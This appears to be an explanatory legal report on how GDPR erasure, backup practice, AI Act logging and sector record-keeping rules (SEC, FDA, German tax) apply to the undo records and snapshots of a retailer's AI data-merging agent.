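A merge complicates deletion because it may have mixed two people's data. Suppose record 5512 belonged to Ana and record 8830 to a stranger with a similar name. The combined record now contains some of Ana's details under the stranger's name. If the retailer deletes Ana's before-image first, it may no longer be able to tell which details are hers. It should use the before-image to separate the two records, erase Ana's data from both, and then delete the before-image. This justifies keeping the before-image for the hours or days that the work takes, but not until day 30.

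The right to erasure has no exception for keeping data to undo mistakes, and only two of its exceptions come close. One of them, for legal claims, may become relevant if someone sues, but a general wish to reverse mistakes is not a legal claim.

The retailer would have difficulty relying on the exception for legal obligations. It might argue that EU law obliges it to keep the copy, because Article 32 calls for the ability to restore data. But Article 32 doesn't name any data that a company must retain. It requires security for the data a company holds, and the retailer can protect its remaining customers' data without keeping Ana's. If the argument succeeded, the right to erasure would mean very little, because any company with an undo function could refuse any erasure request.

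The retailer's remaining argument is that it still needs the particular copy. This argument works only while the retailer has a live record to protect or a mixed record to separate.

### When restriction of processing can bridge the gap

Restriction, which allows storage but almost no other use, sounds ideal for a before-image that the retailer hopes never to open. But it is a right that belongs to the customer. *Article 18 Right to restriction of processing* gives four situations in which a person can demand it:

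- The person disputes the data's accuracy, and the controller needs time to check.
- The processing is unlawful, but the person prefers restriction to erasure.
- The controller no longer needs the data, but the person needs them for a legal claim.
- The person has objected to the processing, and the controller is still checking whether its own grounds outweigh the person's.

None of these allows the retailer to answer a valid erasure request by locking the before-image until day 30. Restriction can cover only the time needed to settle a dispute or decide on a request. The ICO advises organisations, as good practice, to restrict data automatically while they consider a dispute about accuracy or an objection. The retailer could likewise lock Ana's before-image on day 10 while it works out whether it must erase the copy and whether the merge mixed her data with someone else's. If Ana wants the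 merge corrected before the erasure, she can agree to let the retailer keep and use the copy until then.

Restriction can also force the retailer to keep a copy longer than it planned. Suppose another customer, Bram, complains on day 25 that the agent replaced his correct address with a wrong one, and demands restriction while the retailer checks. His before-image is the best evidence of what the record used to contain. *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that most operations on restricted data, including deletion, need the person's permission. If the restriction covers the before-image, the job that deletes old copies on day 30 must skip Bram's.

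The undo program needs a similar check. *Recital 67* of the GDPR's preamble, reproduced by activeMind.legal, suggests restricting data by moving them to another system or making them unavailable to users. Automated filing systems should use technical means to prevent further processing or changes, and should clearly show that the data are restricted. Reversing all 4,000 merges at once would overwrite Bram's restricted record. The program should skip his record until the retailer has his consent or another permitted reason to change it. Under Article 18(3), also reproduced by activeMind.legal, the retailer must tell him before it lifts the restriction.

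A snapshot makes a restriction harder to maintain. If the retailer took one on day 0, it does not record the restriction that Bram obtained on day 25. Restoring the whole snapshot would remove the restriction mark from the live database and make his data available for ordinary use again.

### Old data that the agent was right to correct

Some before-images hold outdated data. Suppose a customer, Clara, told the retailer that she had moved, and the agent correctly replaced her address on day 0. The before-image now contains her old address, which is wrong for deliveries. The accuracy principle requires a company to correct or erase inaccurate data, so at first sight the retailer would have to delete the copy at once.

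The principle may allow the company to keep the before-image, because accuracy depends on the purpose for which the company uses the data. The before-image records what the database contained before the change, not where Clara lives now, and that record is accurate. UK law leads to a similar result. The ICO notes that the Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and an old address that is clearly labelled and dated is neither incorrect nor misleading.

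This defence works only while someone might still need the copy. On day 0 the retailer saves the old data because it doesn't know which of the agent's changes are right. If Clara confirms her new address on day 3, there is no longer a mistake to reverse, so the retailer should then delete the before-image containing her old address. A system that deletes each copy once the customer confirms the change would keep far less data than one that holds every copy for 30 days. If the retailer needs to show that it corrected the address, an audit log entry with the date and the name of the field would normally be enough.

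Deleting before-images early also prevents a later undo from overwriting Clara's correct address. If some before-images remain, the undo program should skip any record that the customer has confirmed or changed since the merge.

The case for early deletion is stronger when the old data could do harm. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a potential tenant's reliability from incorrect information. If the company corrects the tenant's file but keeps the false entry as a before-image, an agent that can search the copies may find the entry and use it again. The company should keep before-images out of the agent's reach and access them only to undo an action. Once the company has established that the entry was false, it no longer needs to be able to restore it.

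## Must an erasure request reach backups and snapshots?

Article 17 of the GDPR has no exception for backups, so the right to erasure applies to every copy of a person's data that a controller holds. Even so, the UK, Danish and French regulators accept that the data may stay in a backup for a time, if the controller doesn't use them or let them return to the live system. Poland's regulator wants them removed from the backup as well. Regulators developed these positions for ordinary backups, which are hard to edit and rarely opened, whereas an undo store, where an agent system keeps its rollback records, may be easy to edit and in use every day.

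Deleting data promptly from the undo store also shortens the time that copies survive in backups. Suppose the retailer's cloud company backs up the whole customer database every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. When Ana asks for erasure on day 10, the retailer deletes her live record and her before-image the same afternoon. Existing backups still contain her data, and the last of them expires on about day 40. If the retailer had left the before-image to expire on day 30, every nightly backup until then would have copied it, and her old address would have survived until about day 60.

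### What European regulators found

The 2025 enforcement exercise offers the broadest evidence of what organisations do with backups, but it wasn't a representative survey. According to the EDPB, the authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten replied. Each authority chose its own targets. Denmark's chose online casinos, for example, and Estonia's and Greece's chose retailers with loyalty programmes. More than half of the replies came from public bodies. Nine authorities ran formal investigations, but elsewhere controllers could often ignore the questionnaire. Some may have done so because they had no procedure for erasure requests or feared an investigation, so the replies may make practice look better than it is.

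Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups, but the EDPB doesn't say what share of controllers had a problem. The authorities found many controllers with no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups, and many that excluded backups by default without giving a reason. The law firm Reed Smith adds, in *EDPB report on the right to erasure*, that some controllers had no way to stop deleted data from returning when they restored a backup. This is worse than slow deletion because it can reverse an erasure that the controller has already confirmed to the person.

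Controllers that did delete data from backups used different methods. Some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, or deleted each backup at a fixed interval such as a month. Some replaced the person's data with random characters, which removes the content with less disruption to the rest of the backup. The EDPB lists this as a good practice. Others handled each request by hand. Several reported trouble with older systems and large cloud services, or said they had to keep each backup intact.

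One controller had a tool that collects all of a person's data when the retention period ends, moves them to a separate, anonymised system that employees can't open, and deletes them a month later. The EDPB calls this "interesting" and lists a similar tool among the good practices. Regulators evidently don't see keeping data briefly in a locked store before deletion as a fault in itself. But the month in this example begins on a date the controller set in advance, so the example doesn't establish that a controller may answer a request like Ana's by locking her data away for another month.

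The EDPB accepts that it "might not always be advisable" to change or delete data in a backup, since a company may need an intact copy after a ransomware attack. A company that leaves the backup alone should keep track of erasure requests and apply them to the restored system "as much as possible". The report's recommendations are not binding, and "as much as possible" allows for some failure, though not by a company that has kept no record of the requests.

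### What counts as undue delay

The EDPB doesn't explain what "without undue delay" in Article 17 means for backups, so a company can't tell from its report whether keeping data in a backup for 30 days, or for a year, is acceptable. The EDPB says only that it may consider guidance on the point. One authority found it difficult to conclude that controllers were erasing data without undue delay when they had no definite retention periods and deleted data in stages over a long time. A fixed expiry date should therefore help a company's case, though the EDPB doesn't say how late that date can be.

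Reed Smith says the authorities themselves asked for guidance on backups, and expects them to examine the subject more closely. No guidance appears to have followed so far. *Löschen aus Backups* (2026), an article in the German trade journal Datenschutz PRAXIS, came out five months after the report. It still starts from the report's recommendations and describes deletion from backups as a difficult balancing act.

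The word "undue" is probably the soundest legal basis for leaving data in a backup. A controller can argue that a delay is justified for as long as editing the backup would endanger other people's data. The German blog datenschutz notizen argues instead that the duty to secure data makes keeping backups a legal obligation, which would bring them within one of the exceptions to the right to erasure. The objection raised for before-images applies here too, because a duty to be able to restore data doesn't require the controller to keep Ana's data.

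### Where national regulators draw the line

The best-known test comes from the UK regulator, the ICO. It tells companies to take steps to erase data from backups as well as live systems, but the steps depend on the company's circumstances, retention schedule and technology. A company that can't overwrite a backup immediately must put the data "beyond use", which means that it simply holds the backup until replacing it on an established schedule, and doesn't use the data for anything else. The company must also be "absolutely clear" with the person who asked for erasure about what will happen to the copies. The ICO thinks that holding data this way may be unlikely to pose a significant risk, depending on the context.

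The test is older than the GDPR. The ICO set it out in 2012, in guidance on deleting data under the UK's previous data protection law. As datenschutz notizen summarises it, a company could put data beyond use if it met four conditions:

- It is unable to use the data to make a decision about anyone or in a way that affects them, or will not try to.
- It gives no other organisation access to the data.
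- It protects the data with appropriate technical and organisational security.
- It commits itself to deleting the data permanently if or when this becomes possible.

The 2012 guidance also warned that a company might still have to produce data put beyond use if a court ordered it to, since the company still holds them.

*Data deletion from backups* (2025), a comparison by the Polish consultancy ODO 24, explains that under the Danish regulator's approach, a company must delete a person's data from a backup if this is technically possible. It usually is if, for example, the backup isn't compressed and is as easy to edit as the live system. If the company can't delete the data, it should keep a register of the records it must delete again after a restore, without repeating the personal data there.

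The Danish law firm Njord Law explains in *Sletning af persondata* that to edit a typical backup, staff have to load it, delete the record and repack the backup. If they do this for every request, they may corrupt the backup and discover the damage only when they need it. Leaving one person's data in place until the backup expires is the smaller risk, and Njord Law reports that the regulator has confirmed this view. The argument for waiting is weaker when the data are sensitive or the backup will last for years, because leaving the data in place is then riskier, while the risk of editing the backup stays the same.

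The Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, also checks whether companies are prepared for a restore. In its form for inspection visits, *Spørgeskema om procedurer for sletning i forbindelse med behandling af personoplysninger*, it asks how companies prevent deleted data from returning when they load an old backup. It also asks how they protect the logs of their deletion runs, since they will have to repeat those runs after the restore. If a company keeps its only deletion log inside the database, restoring that database will remove the recent entries it needs to repeat the deletions.

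Accounts of the French position conflict. ODO 24 describes the French regulator, the CNIL, as more liberal than Denmark's: a company erases the live data, tells the person when the backups will expire and leaves the backups alone. TechTarget, a technology publisher, also reports that the CNIL doesn't require deletion from backups, but it takes the words it attributes to the regulator from a blog by Quantum, a data storage company. The CNIL's own *Prepare for the exercise of people's rights* (2020), written for software developers, suggests erasing data in backups too, or providing an alternative that doesn't restore the erased data. It presents these as possible ways to implement the right, not as minimum measures. A company could choose the second option and let its backups expire, but it would need a working method of keeping Ana's data out of a restored system.

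For the Netherlands, ODO 24 reports only the regulator's recognition that companies can't always remove one person's data from a backup. The example given is magnetic tape, which a company can't easily edit in place, so it doesn't support the same allowance for an undo store on an ordinary disk.

Poland's regulator, UODO, is the strictest. A data protection officer asked UODO whether a company could leave data in a backup until the company overwrote or deleted the copy, if it used the data only to restore a system in an emergency. In *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025), UODO answered that the company must erase the data from backups too, without undue delay, unless one of the exceptions in Article 17 applies. Being unable to delete single records from a backup is not one of those exceptions, and a company can't refuse a justified request because the work would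 take too long. UODO also relied on Article 25, under which a company should use a backup system designed to make erasure possible.

Where deleting a single record could damage the rest of a backup, UODO refers to advice from Poland's digital ministry to restore the backup, delete the record and make a new backup. Doing this for Ana alone would mean restoring up to 30 copies of the retailer's whole database. Collecting requests and processing them once a month would save work but achieve little. If the retailer did the work on day 30, about 20 of the 30 backups that held her data on day 10 would have expired, and the last would expire ten days later.

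The Polish procedure makes a much bigger difference when backups are kept for a long time. ODO 24 gives the example of a company that keeps daily backups for ten days and monthly backups for a year. If the company never edits them, the data of a person who asks for erasure disappears from the daily backups within ten days but may remain in a monthly one for up to a year. Saying that the data will expire "on schedule" is a much worse answer for that person than for Ana.

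ODO 24 considers the Polish procedure practically impossible. It argues that any edit damages a backup's integrity, and that the EU's NIS 2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for essential organisations, in practice depends on backups that nobody can change for a set period. It concludes that a company must choose between good security and following the Polish regulator's view. This overstates the conflict, because a company can keep unchangeable backups for only a short time. But the security concern is real, because if staff can edit a backup to remove Ana's data, an intruder who takes over a staff account may be able to alter or destroy the backup too.

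The Polish answer is also not a formal ruling. It appeared in a bulletin where UODO (2025) warns at the front that not every article is the authority's official position, although this article describes its view as the authority's. The digital ministry has been more lenient. ODO 24 reports that the ministry's guide for financial technology firms allowed a company to delete the data together with the whole backup once the backup was no longer useful. The company had to secure the backup, use it only for its intended purpose and set a storage period in line with industry standards. Less than three months after the article appeared, the EDPB accepted that editing a backup may be inadvisable. The article still matters to a company with Polish customers, because those customers can complain to the authority that published it.

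When a consumer requests deletion, section 7022 of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act lets a business delay deleting data on an archived or backup system. The business may wait until it restores that system to active use, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. The rule sets no time limit, although the Act separately forbids a business to keep data for longer than is reasonably necessary. European regulators, by contrast, ask when a backup will expire.

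### Decisions about archives and copied mailboxes

Few decisions seem to depend on a backup copy, and the EDPB's report describes no fine or order that did. Two other cases come close, one about an archive that couldn't delete data and one about a backup that a company searched.

In June 2017 Berlin's data protection authority inspected Deutsche Wohnen, a large property company, and found that its electronic archive of tenants' data had no way to delete what the company no longer needed. The files included pay slips, bank statements, and tax and health insurance details, some of them years old. The authority told the company to change the system. When inspectors returned in March 2019, the company had begun preparing a replacement but hadn't cleared the old data. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.5 million for breaking the data protection principles and for failing to build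 data protection into the archive's design.

The litigation that followed was mostly about who could be fined. A Berlin court closed the case in February 2021 because the authority hadn't attributed the offence to an individual within the company. On appeal, a higher court referred the question to the CJEU, which held in December 2023 that a regulator can fine a company without first identifying a responsible individual, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In January 2024 the higher court sent the case back to the lower court. These rulings did not settle whether the archive was lawful.

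The CJEU's ruling on fault affects anyone who builds an undo store. The court held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the GDPR, even if it didn't know that it was breaking the law. A retailer with customers in the EU can foresee erasure requests. If it buys an agent system whose undo store can't delete one person's data, it will find it hard to claim that it didn't foresee the problem.

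In July 2024, the Italian regulator ruled against Selectra, which had used backup software to copy a sales agent's mailbox while he worked with the company. Selectra kept messages and access logs for three years after such relationships ended. It later searched the copies for evidence and used what it found in a lawsuit against the agent. Selectra said it needed the backups for security and to keep its business running. The regulator found that those aims didn't justify systematically copying mailboxes and keeping the contents for so long, and that the system allowed the company to reconstruct a person's work in detail. It also rejected preparing for possible litigation as a reason, because a company may process data to defend its rights only in a current or impending dispute. It fined Selectra €80,000 and barred it from further using the data it had extracted with the software.

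The Selectra backup was not "beyond use" in the UK sense, because the company had opened it to find out about a particular person and then acted on what it found. The retailer would do something similar if a manager looked through the before-images to see where a customer used to live, or if the agent searched them for clues about whether two customer records belonged to the same person. Each such search would also weaken the retailer's claim that it keeps the before-images only to reverse errors.

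Ordinary systems get no special tolerance for late erasure. Denmark's Eastern High Court fined the hotel chain Arp-Hansen one million kroner for missing erasure deadlines on about 500,000 customer profiles, according to IAPP's *Denmark's High Court fines hotel chain over data storage* (2023). The case wasn't about backups, but a regulator could treat an undo store the same way if it considered the store part of the working system.

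### Does the tolerance cover an undo store?

The retailer can delete Ana's before-image without touching anyone else's. The main reason for leaving backups alone therefore doesn't apply, even though the retailer could call its table of before-images a backup because the table exists so that staff can restore lost data. Under the Danish test, the retailer must delete Ana's before-image. The UK test gives it no more time, because the ICO developed "beyond use" for data that a company can't overwrite at once. Deleting her row also doesn't make it harder to restore the addresses of the other customers whose records the agent merged.

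Another obstacle is that staff open the undo store whenever the agent makes a mistake, and every rollback changes customers' records. If Ana's before-image is still in the store on day 20, restoring it uses her data in a way that affects her. The company could program the undo function to skip her record, but if it can find the record to skip it, it can normally delete it too.

The Californian delay would offer little help either. If a customer in California asked for deletion on day 10, the delay would end when the retailer used the store on day 20 to reverse a faulty merge, provided that counts as a commercial purpose. It probably does, because the Act defines commercial purposes broadly as advancing someone's commercial or economic interests. If staff used the store every week, the delay would probably last no more than a week.

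If the retailer has its agent carry out the erasure, a system like Planarian will first save a new before-image of Ana's record. Njord Law says that data are not deleted if they vanish only from the user's screen while the software keeps them in the background in case the deletion was a mistake, because somebody can reasonably restore them. The erasure job must therefore run outside the undo function or delete its own before-image as its last step. The retailer might defend waiting a day or two to delete the before-image, in case the agent erased the wrong customer's record. Thirty days would be much harder to defend, since staff can check the customer's identity before the erasure starts.

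The retailer doesn't have to scrub every disk, however. Deleting a file often removes only the reference to it, and the content stays on the disk until new data overwrite it. According to Njord Law, the Danish regulator treats such remnants as deleted because nobody can reach them by reasonable means. The law firm adds that more valuable or sensitive data call for more thorough deletion, because someone might try harder to recover them. This reasoning applies to the remnants of a before-image that the retailer has deleted from its table, but not to a file that a snapshot still preserves.

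Snapshots are harder to classify. A company often can't remove one file from a snapshot without deleting the whole snapshot. Regulators accept this kind of difficulty for ordinary backups. But a company may go for years without opening a backup tape, while an agent may return to a snapshot several times in an hour. The company also decides what goes into the snapshots, how often the system takes them and when it deletes them. The Polish regulator's argument from Article 25 is therefore stronger for snapshots than for old tapes, because a company choosing an agent system today can take erasure into account.

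The retailer can usually avoid the problem by deleting the snapshots as soon as the merge finishes, so that none are left when Ana writes on day 10. If it keeps some longer, perhaps because the job failed and engineers are investigating, it should block the agent's access to them and set a deletion date. Ana's request would then be a reason to finish the investigation sooner, or to extract what the engineers need and delete the rest.

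The retailer might also try to make its undo store more like a backup. For example, after seven days it could move the remaining before-images to a compressed archive that neither the agent nor ordinary staff can open. This would reduce the risk of misuse and come closer to the UK conditions, but it would also make Ana's data harder to delete. After Deutsche Wohnen, the retailer would be unwise to rely on a technical obstacle that it had designed itself. If it could still delete single records from the archive, customers would have the same protection without this drawback.

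The retailer should also check which backups copy the undo store. A monthly backup kept for a year would preserve before-images long after the 30-day undo window had closed, when the retailer no longer had any reason to restore them. It can therefore leave the undo store out of its long-term backups.

Now that only the 30-day nightly backups hold Ana's data, the retailer can tell her exactly when the last copy will be gone. On day 12 it might write that it has erased her live record and the undo copy, that her data will remain in closed backups until day 40, and that it will erase her data again if it restores a backup before then. If it also kept monthly backups of the customer database for a year, it would have to give her a date many months away and explain why it couldn't remove her data sooner.

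## Which laws require a record of changes to be kept, and for how long?

Some laws require a company to log what its systems did, and others require it to keep the earlier data recoverable after a change. Only the second kind would require the retailer to store Ana's old address. The EU's AI Act requires only logs, kept for at least six months, and that part of the Act applies only from December 2027. The laws that require recoverable data cover particular industries or types of record, and most require companies to keep it for years.

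The retailer probably has neither duty for the customer database that the merge agent works on. It may have to keep changes to its accounts recoverable, and it would have further duties if it used agents to hire staff or assess credit.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logging only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that product needs an outside assessment.

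Tidying a shop's customer list falls under neither annex, and a system isn't high-risk just because it is an agent. The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes that authorities will use to record which systems each assessor is competent to assess.

Even in a sensitive area, a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that detects duplicates among many applications. The retailer shouldn't rely on that example if it uses its merge agent on job applications, because the agent also combines and overwrites the duplicates it finds. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and authorities can ask to see them.

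Suppose instead that the retailer buys a second agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments. This agent assesses people's credit, so the logging duties will apply to it.

These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I products. EU lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The separate Digital Omnibus proposals on personal data are still under negotiation.

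A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so it can still cover a copy that a retailer buys in 2028. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and it is unclear from the regulation whether this counts as a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

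The regulation did not change the wording of the logging articles, but it may narrow their scope. The European Commission can limit certain duties for AI in Annex I products where a product law already gives equal protection. It can do this for the articles on what a system must log and how long its provider must keep the log, but not for the article on the system's user. Machinery is no longer under the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including one on keeping logs, in time for August 2028.

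### What the log must contain

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically capable of logging events automatically over its lifetime. Other articles determine how long each log entry must be kept.

The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification;
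- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

For most systems, the Act requires nothing more. An entry for the instalment agent might show that on 3 March at 10:15, version 4.2 assessed application 7731 and recommended refusal, and that a named employee confirmed it. The retailer could see from such entries that refusals had doubled since the last update, without having the applicants' salaries in the log.

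Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the only use for which the law lists the minimum contents of a log. The system must record when each use began and ended, which reference database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The log must therefore hold some of the content itself, such as the image of a face. The lack of a similar list for other systems suggests that lawmakers deliberately chose not to require logs to hold content generally.

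People will still disagree about which events are "relevant". If the instalment agent misread a bank statement, an investigator can't find the error from a log entry that records only the refusal. The provider could log the full text that the agent read, but this would fill the log with financial details. A reference to the bank statement and its version would usually be enough, as long as the statement still exists. If the retailer later has to erase the statement, the log will still show that the agent made a decision and what kind of document it used, but nobody will be able to repeat the assessment.

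There is little official guidance on this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest are still in development. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published practical advice in its *Records guide*, but the guide isn't binding and AESIA wrote it before the Digital Omnibus became law.

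### Six months, and who must keep the log

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Each duty covers only the logs that the company controls. If the instalment agent runs on its provider's servers and the retailer can't access the logs, the provider must keep them. If the retailer exports a copy each night, both companies hold logs about the same applicants, and an erasure request may apply to both sets of logs. Exporting only what the retailer needs for its own monitoring would reduce this duplication.

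Six months is a minimum, and the right period may be longer. An applicant who learns in month eight that the retailer refused her unfairly will want to know what the agent did. To keep the log beyond six months, the retailer must justify the period under the GDPR's storage limitation rule. It can justify a year by showing that complaints often arrive that late. Financial institutions instead keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires.

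Each article also allows exceptions where EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The Act itself gives an example of a specific duty to delete that can override the minimum. When police use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect, they generally need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses it, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document each use in the police file, so a record of the search remains after the data is deleted.

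### Securities firms must be able to re-create old records

A log with little detail would not satisfy the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4, which specifies the business records that securities brokers and dealers must preserve. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives the rule's text as of July 2026. A firm that keeps these records electronically must choose between two methods.

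SEC rules give regulated firms two ways to keep electronic records. They can store the records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or they can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail, an option the SEC added in amendments printed in the Federal Register (2022). The trail must include every change and deletion, when it happened and, if applicable, which individual made it. It must also include any other information that "will permit re-creation of the original record if it is modified or deleted".

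This requirement removes the usual difference between an audit log and a rollback record. If a broker's agent changes a customer's address in a record that the rule covers, the system must still be able to produce the old address, so an entry reading "address changed" isn't enough. The rule's reference to an individual also fits agents poorly, so a cautious firm would record both the agent and the employee who started the job.

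Firms must keep some core records for at least six years and many others, including business communications, for at least three. They must keep a customer's account information for at least six years after they collected, replaced or updated it, or after the account closed, whichever came first. A 30-day undo window is far too short for these records, but a firm can still empty its agent's undo store after 30 days if its official recordkeeping system keeps the earlier versions.

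Under this rule, the broker should correct an agent's mistake by adding new entries, so that the trail shows the original data, the error and the repair. Restoring the recordkeeping system from a week-old snapshot would lose the trail of everything that had happened since. The rule also requires a backup system or another form of redundancy, which may mean keeping another full set of the same personal data.

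Storing records in a format that nobody can erase can lead a firm to keep data too long. If a firm stores messages it must keep for three years with account records it must keep for six, and can delete only the whole storage unit, the messages will remain for six years. The audit-trail method gives the firm more freedom to delete each record when its own period ends.

The rule's scope is also unclear. It covers communications relating to the firm's "business as such", including internal ones. An AI agent's email to a customer about a trade plainly qualifies, but it is uncertain whether the agent's exchanges with its own software tools do, so a cautious firm may save the full text of both for three years. The trade association SIFMA complains of "massive over-retention" in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026). Its evidence comes from small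 informal surveys of firms that would benefit from looser rules, so it is weak support for any particular figure, but firms do have an incentive to keep more than the rule requires.

ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. A proposal alone wouldn't release firms from the present rule.

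### Drug records and company accounts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar requirement for electronic records that companies must keep under its rules, such as records of drug production and clinical trials. Under 21 CFR 11.10(e), a computer must automatically log the date and time of entries and actions that create, modify or delete such a record. Under the same provision, "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". This rule carries over a practice from paper laboratory notebooks, where staff cross out a mistake with a single line so that the old entry stays legible.

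Suppose an agent corrects a patient's blood pressure in a trial database from 150 to 105. An inspector must be able to see both numbers. The SEC requires an audit trail that lets the firm re-create the whole record, while the FDA requires changed information to stay visible. In this example, both would require the system to keep the 150.

The FDA provision requires a company to keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to. Other rules set that period, which for production records of a batch of medicine is generally at least one year after the batch's expiry date. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said that it intended to use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provision, but that companies must still follow the underlying rules on records. A company that dropped its audit trail because of that guidance could be unable to prove that its data were reliable.

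Some EU countries have comparable rules for ordinary businesses. Germany's tax code forbids a company to alter a bookkeeping entry in a way that makes its original content impossible to determine. Companies must generally keep their books for ten years and supporting documents such as invoices for eight. If the retailer is subject to German tax law and its agent charges a customer twice, the accounts must still show the wrong charge as well as the refund. Restoring the previous day's copy of the ledger would hide the wrong charge.

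The customer database is not normally part of the books. But it can become part of them by accident if the retailer's invoices don't store the customer's address and the software fetches the current one whenever someone opens an old invoice. The faulty merge would then have changed thousands of past invoices. A retailer that saves the address in each invoice can delete the before-images from the customer database without damaging its accounts.

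### Regulators that limit logs

Data protection regulators also advise limits on how long logs are kept, because a log of who did what also records people's behaviour. In a 2021 recommendation on logging, France's CNIL advises companies to keep logs of the access, creation, modification and deletion of personal data for between six months and one year. A break-in or an employee's misuse of customer data may take months to come to light, so a log kept for only a week would be of little use. But an employer can also use the same log to see what each member of staff did all day. The CNIL accepts a longer period where the company can justify it, for example because a law requires it.

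The recommendation isn't binding. A company that keeps a high-risk system's log for six months to a year would normally satisfy both the recommendation and the AI Act.

Italy's regulator is much stricter about workplace email metadata, the details that mail servers log automatically, such as sender, recipient, time, message size and sometimes the subject line. In guidance revised in June 2024, it says employers should normally keep this metadata for no more than 21 days. An earlier version allowed seven days, with a possible extension of 48 hours. The regulator is concerned that employers could use the metadata to monitor staff remotely, which Italian labour law restricts. An employer that wants to keep it longer must show a specific need, and may otherwise have to reach an agreement with staff representatives or get permission from the labour inspectorate.

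This limit and the AI Act can both apply when a company uses an agent. Suppose an Italian company uses a high-risk recruitment agent that writes to applicants from a personnel officer's mailbox. The mail server's log and the agent's log are separate records, so the company can delete the server log after 21 days and keep the agent's log for six months. If the agent's log also lists every message the officer sends, the company could use it to monitor the officer in the same way. The company should leave those details out unless it needs them to supervise the agent.

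If it does need them, it can raise the matter with its staff early. Article 26(7) of the AI Act already requires an employer to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and the same talks could settle how long to keep the log.

Spain's AEPD names no period for agents' logs, and a litigation hold can suspend deletion under any of these schedules.

### The exception for legal obligations

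A company may be able to refuse a customer's erasure request under Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR if an EU or member state law that applies to the company requires it to keep the data. The exception covers only what that law requires.

German bookkeeping rules meet this test. If Ana bought a lamp last year, a retailer subject to those rules can keep the invoice with her name and address after it erases her customer record. The invoice doesn't justify keeping the before-image of that record, because the tax code doesn't require the retailer to keep the before-image. Staff also need to know when the obligation to keep the invoice ends, because the exception to erasure ends at the same time.

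The AI Act's logging duty will also meet the test once it applies. The retailer could then keep Ana's application number in the instalment agent's log for six months. The exception would not cover a full transcript of her conversation with the agent if a shorter entry would satisfy Article 12.

A US record-keeping rule does not qualify for the exemption from erasure in Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR. Suppose Ana also had an account with a New York broker that offers its services to people in the EU. If she closed the account and asked for erasure, Rule 17a-4 would oblige the broker to keep her account information for years, but the broker could not use that obligation to refuse her request under Article 17(3)(b).

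The broker can still argue that none of the grounds for erasure applies, because it still needs the data to meet its regulator's requirements. It would have to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, since the legal obligation basis in Article 6 is also limited to EU and member state law. Ana could then object, and the broker would have to show that its reasons override hers. The threat of SEC penalties is a strong reason, but a European regulator or court would judge it case by case. The broker would strengthen its position by keeping only the records that the rule lists and blocking every other use of them.

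An investment firm in the EU can rely on the exception for any records that EU financial services law requires it to keep.

### Do the AI Act and the GDPR contradict each other?

The AI Act and the GDPR can seem to conflict over how long to keep a record. Suppose that in 2028 Ana asks a retailer to erase her data, two months after its AI agent refused to let her pay in instalments. The AI Act requires the retailer to keep the agent's log for at least six months, while the GDPR requires it to erase her data without undue delay.

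The AI Act's minimum retention period gives way to data protection law, and the GDPR's right to erasure gives way to legal obligations under EU law. On a careless reading, each law defers to the other and the conflict is left unresolved.

The sensible reading is that Ana's request alone doesn't make data protection law "provide otherwise", because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal obligations and so permits keeping a necessary log entry. Data protection law would provide otherwise if a more specific rule required earlier deletion, as with the police search that lacks authorisation. No court appears to have ruled on the point, and none could have applied the logging duties yet.

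Article 2(7) of the AI Act, which states that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, does not settle the matter in Ana's favour, because a retailer that relies on Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR is applying the GDPR. The comparison in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act already contained the same rule before 2026, with a different cross-reference.

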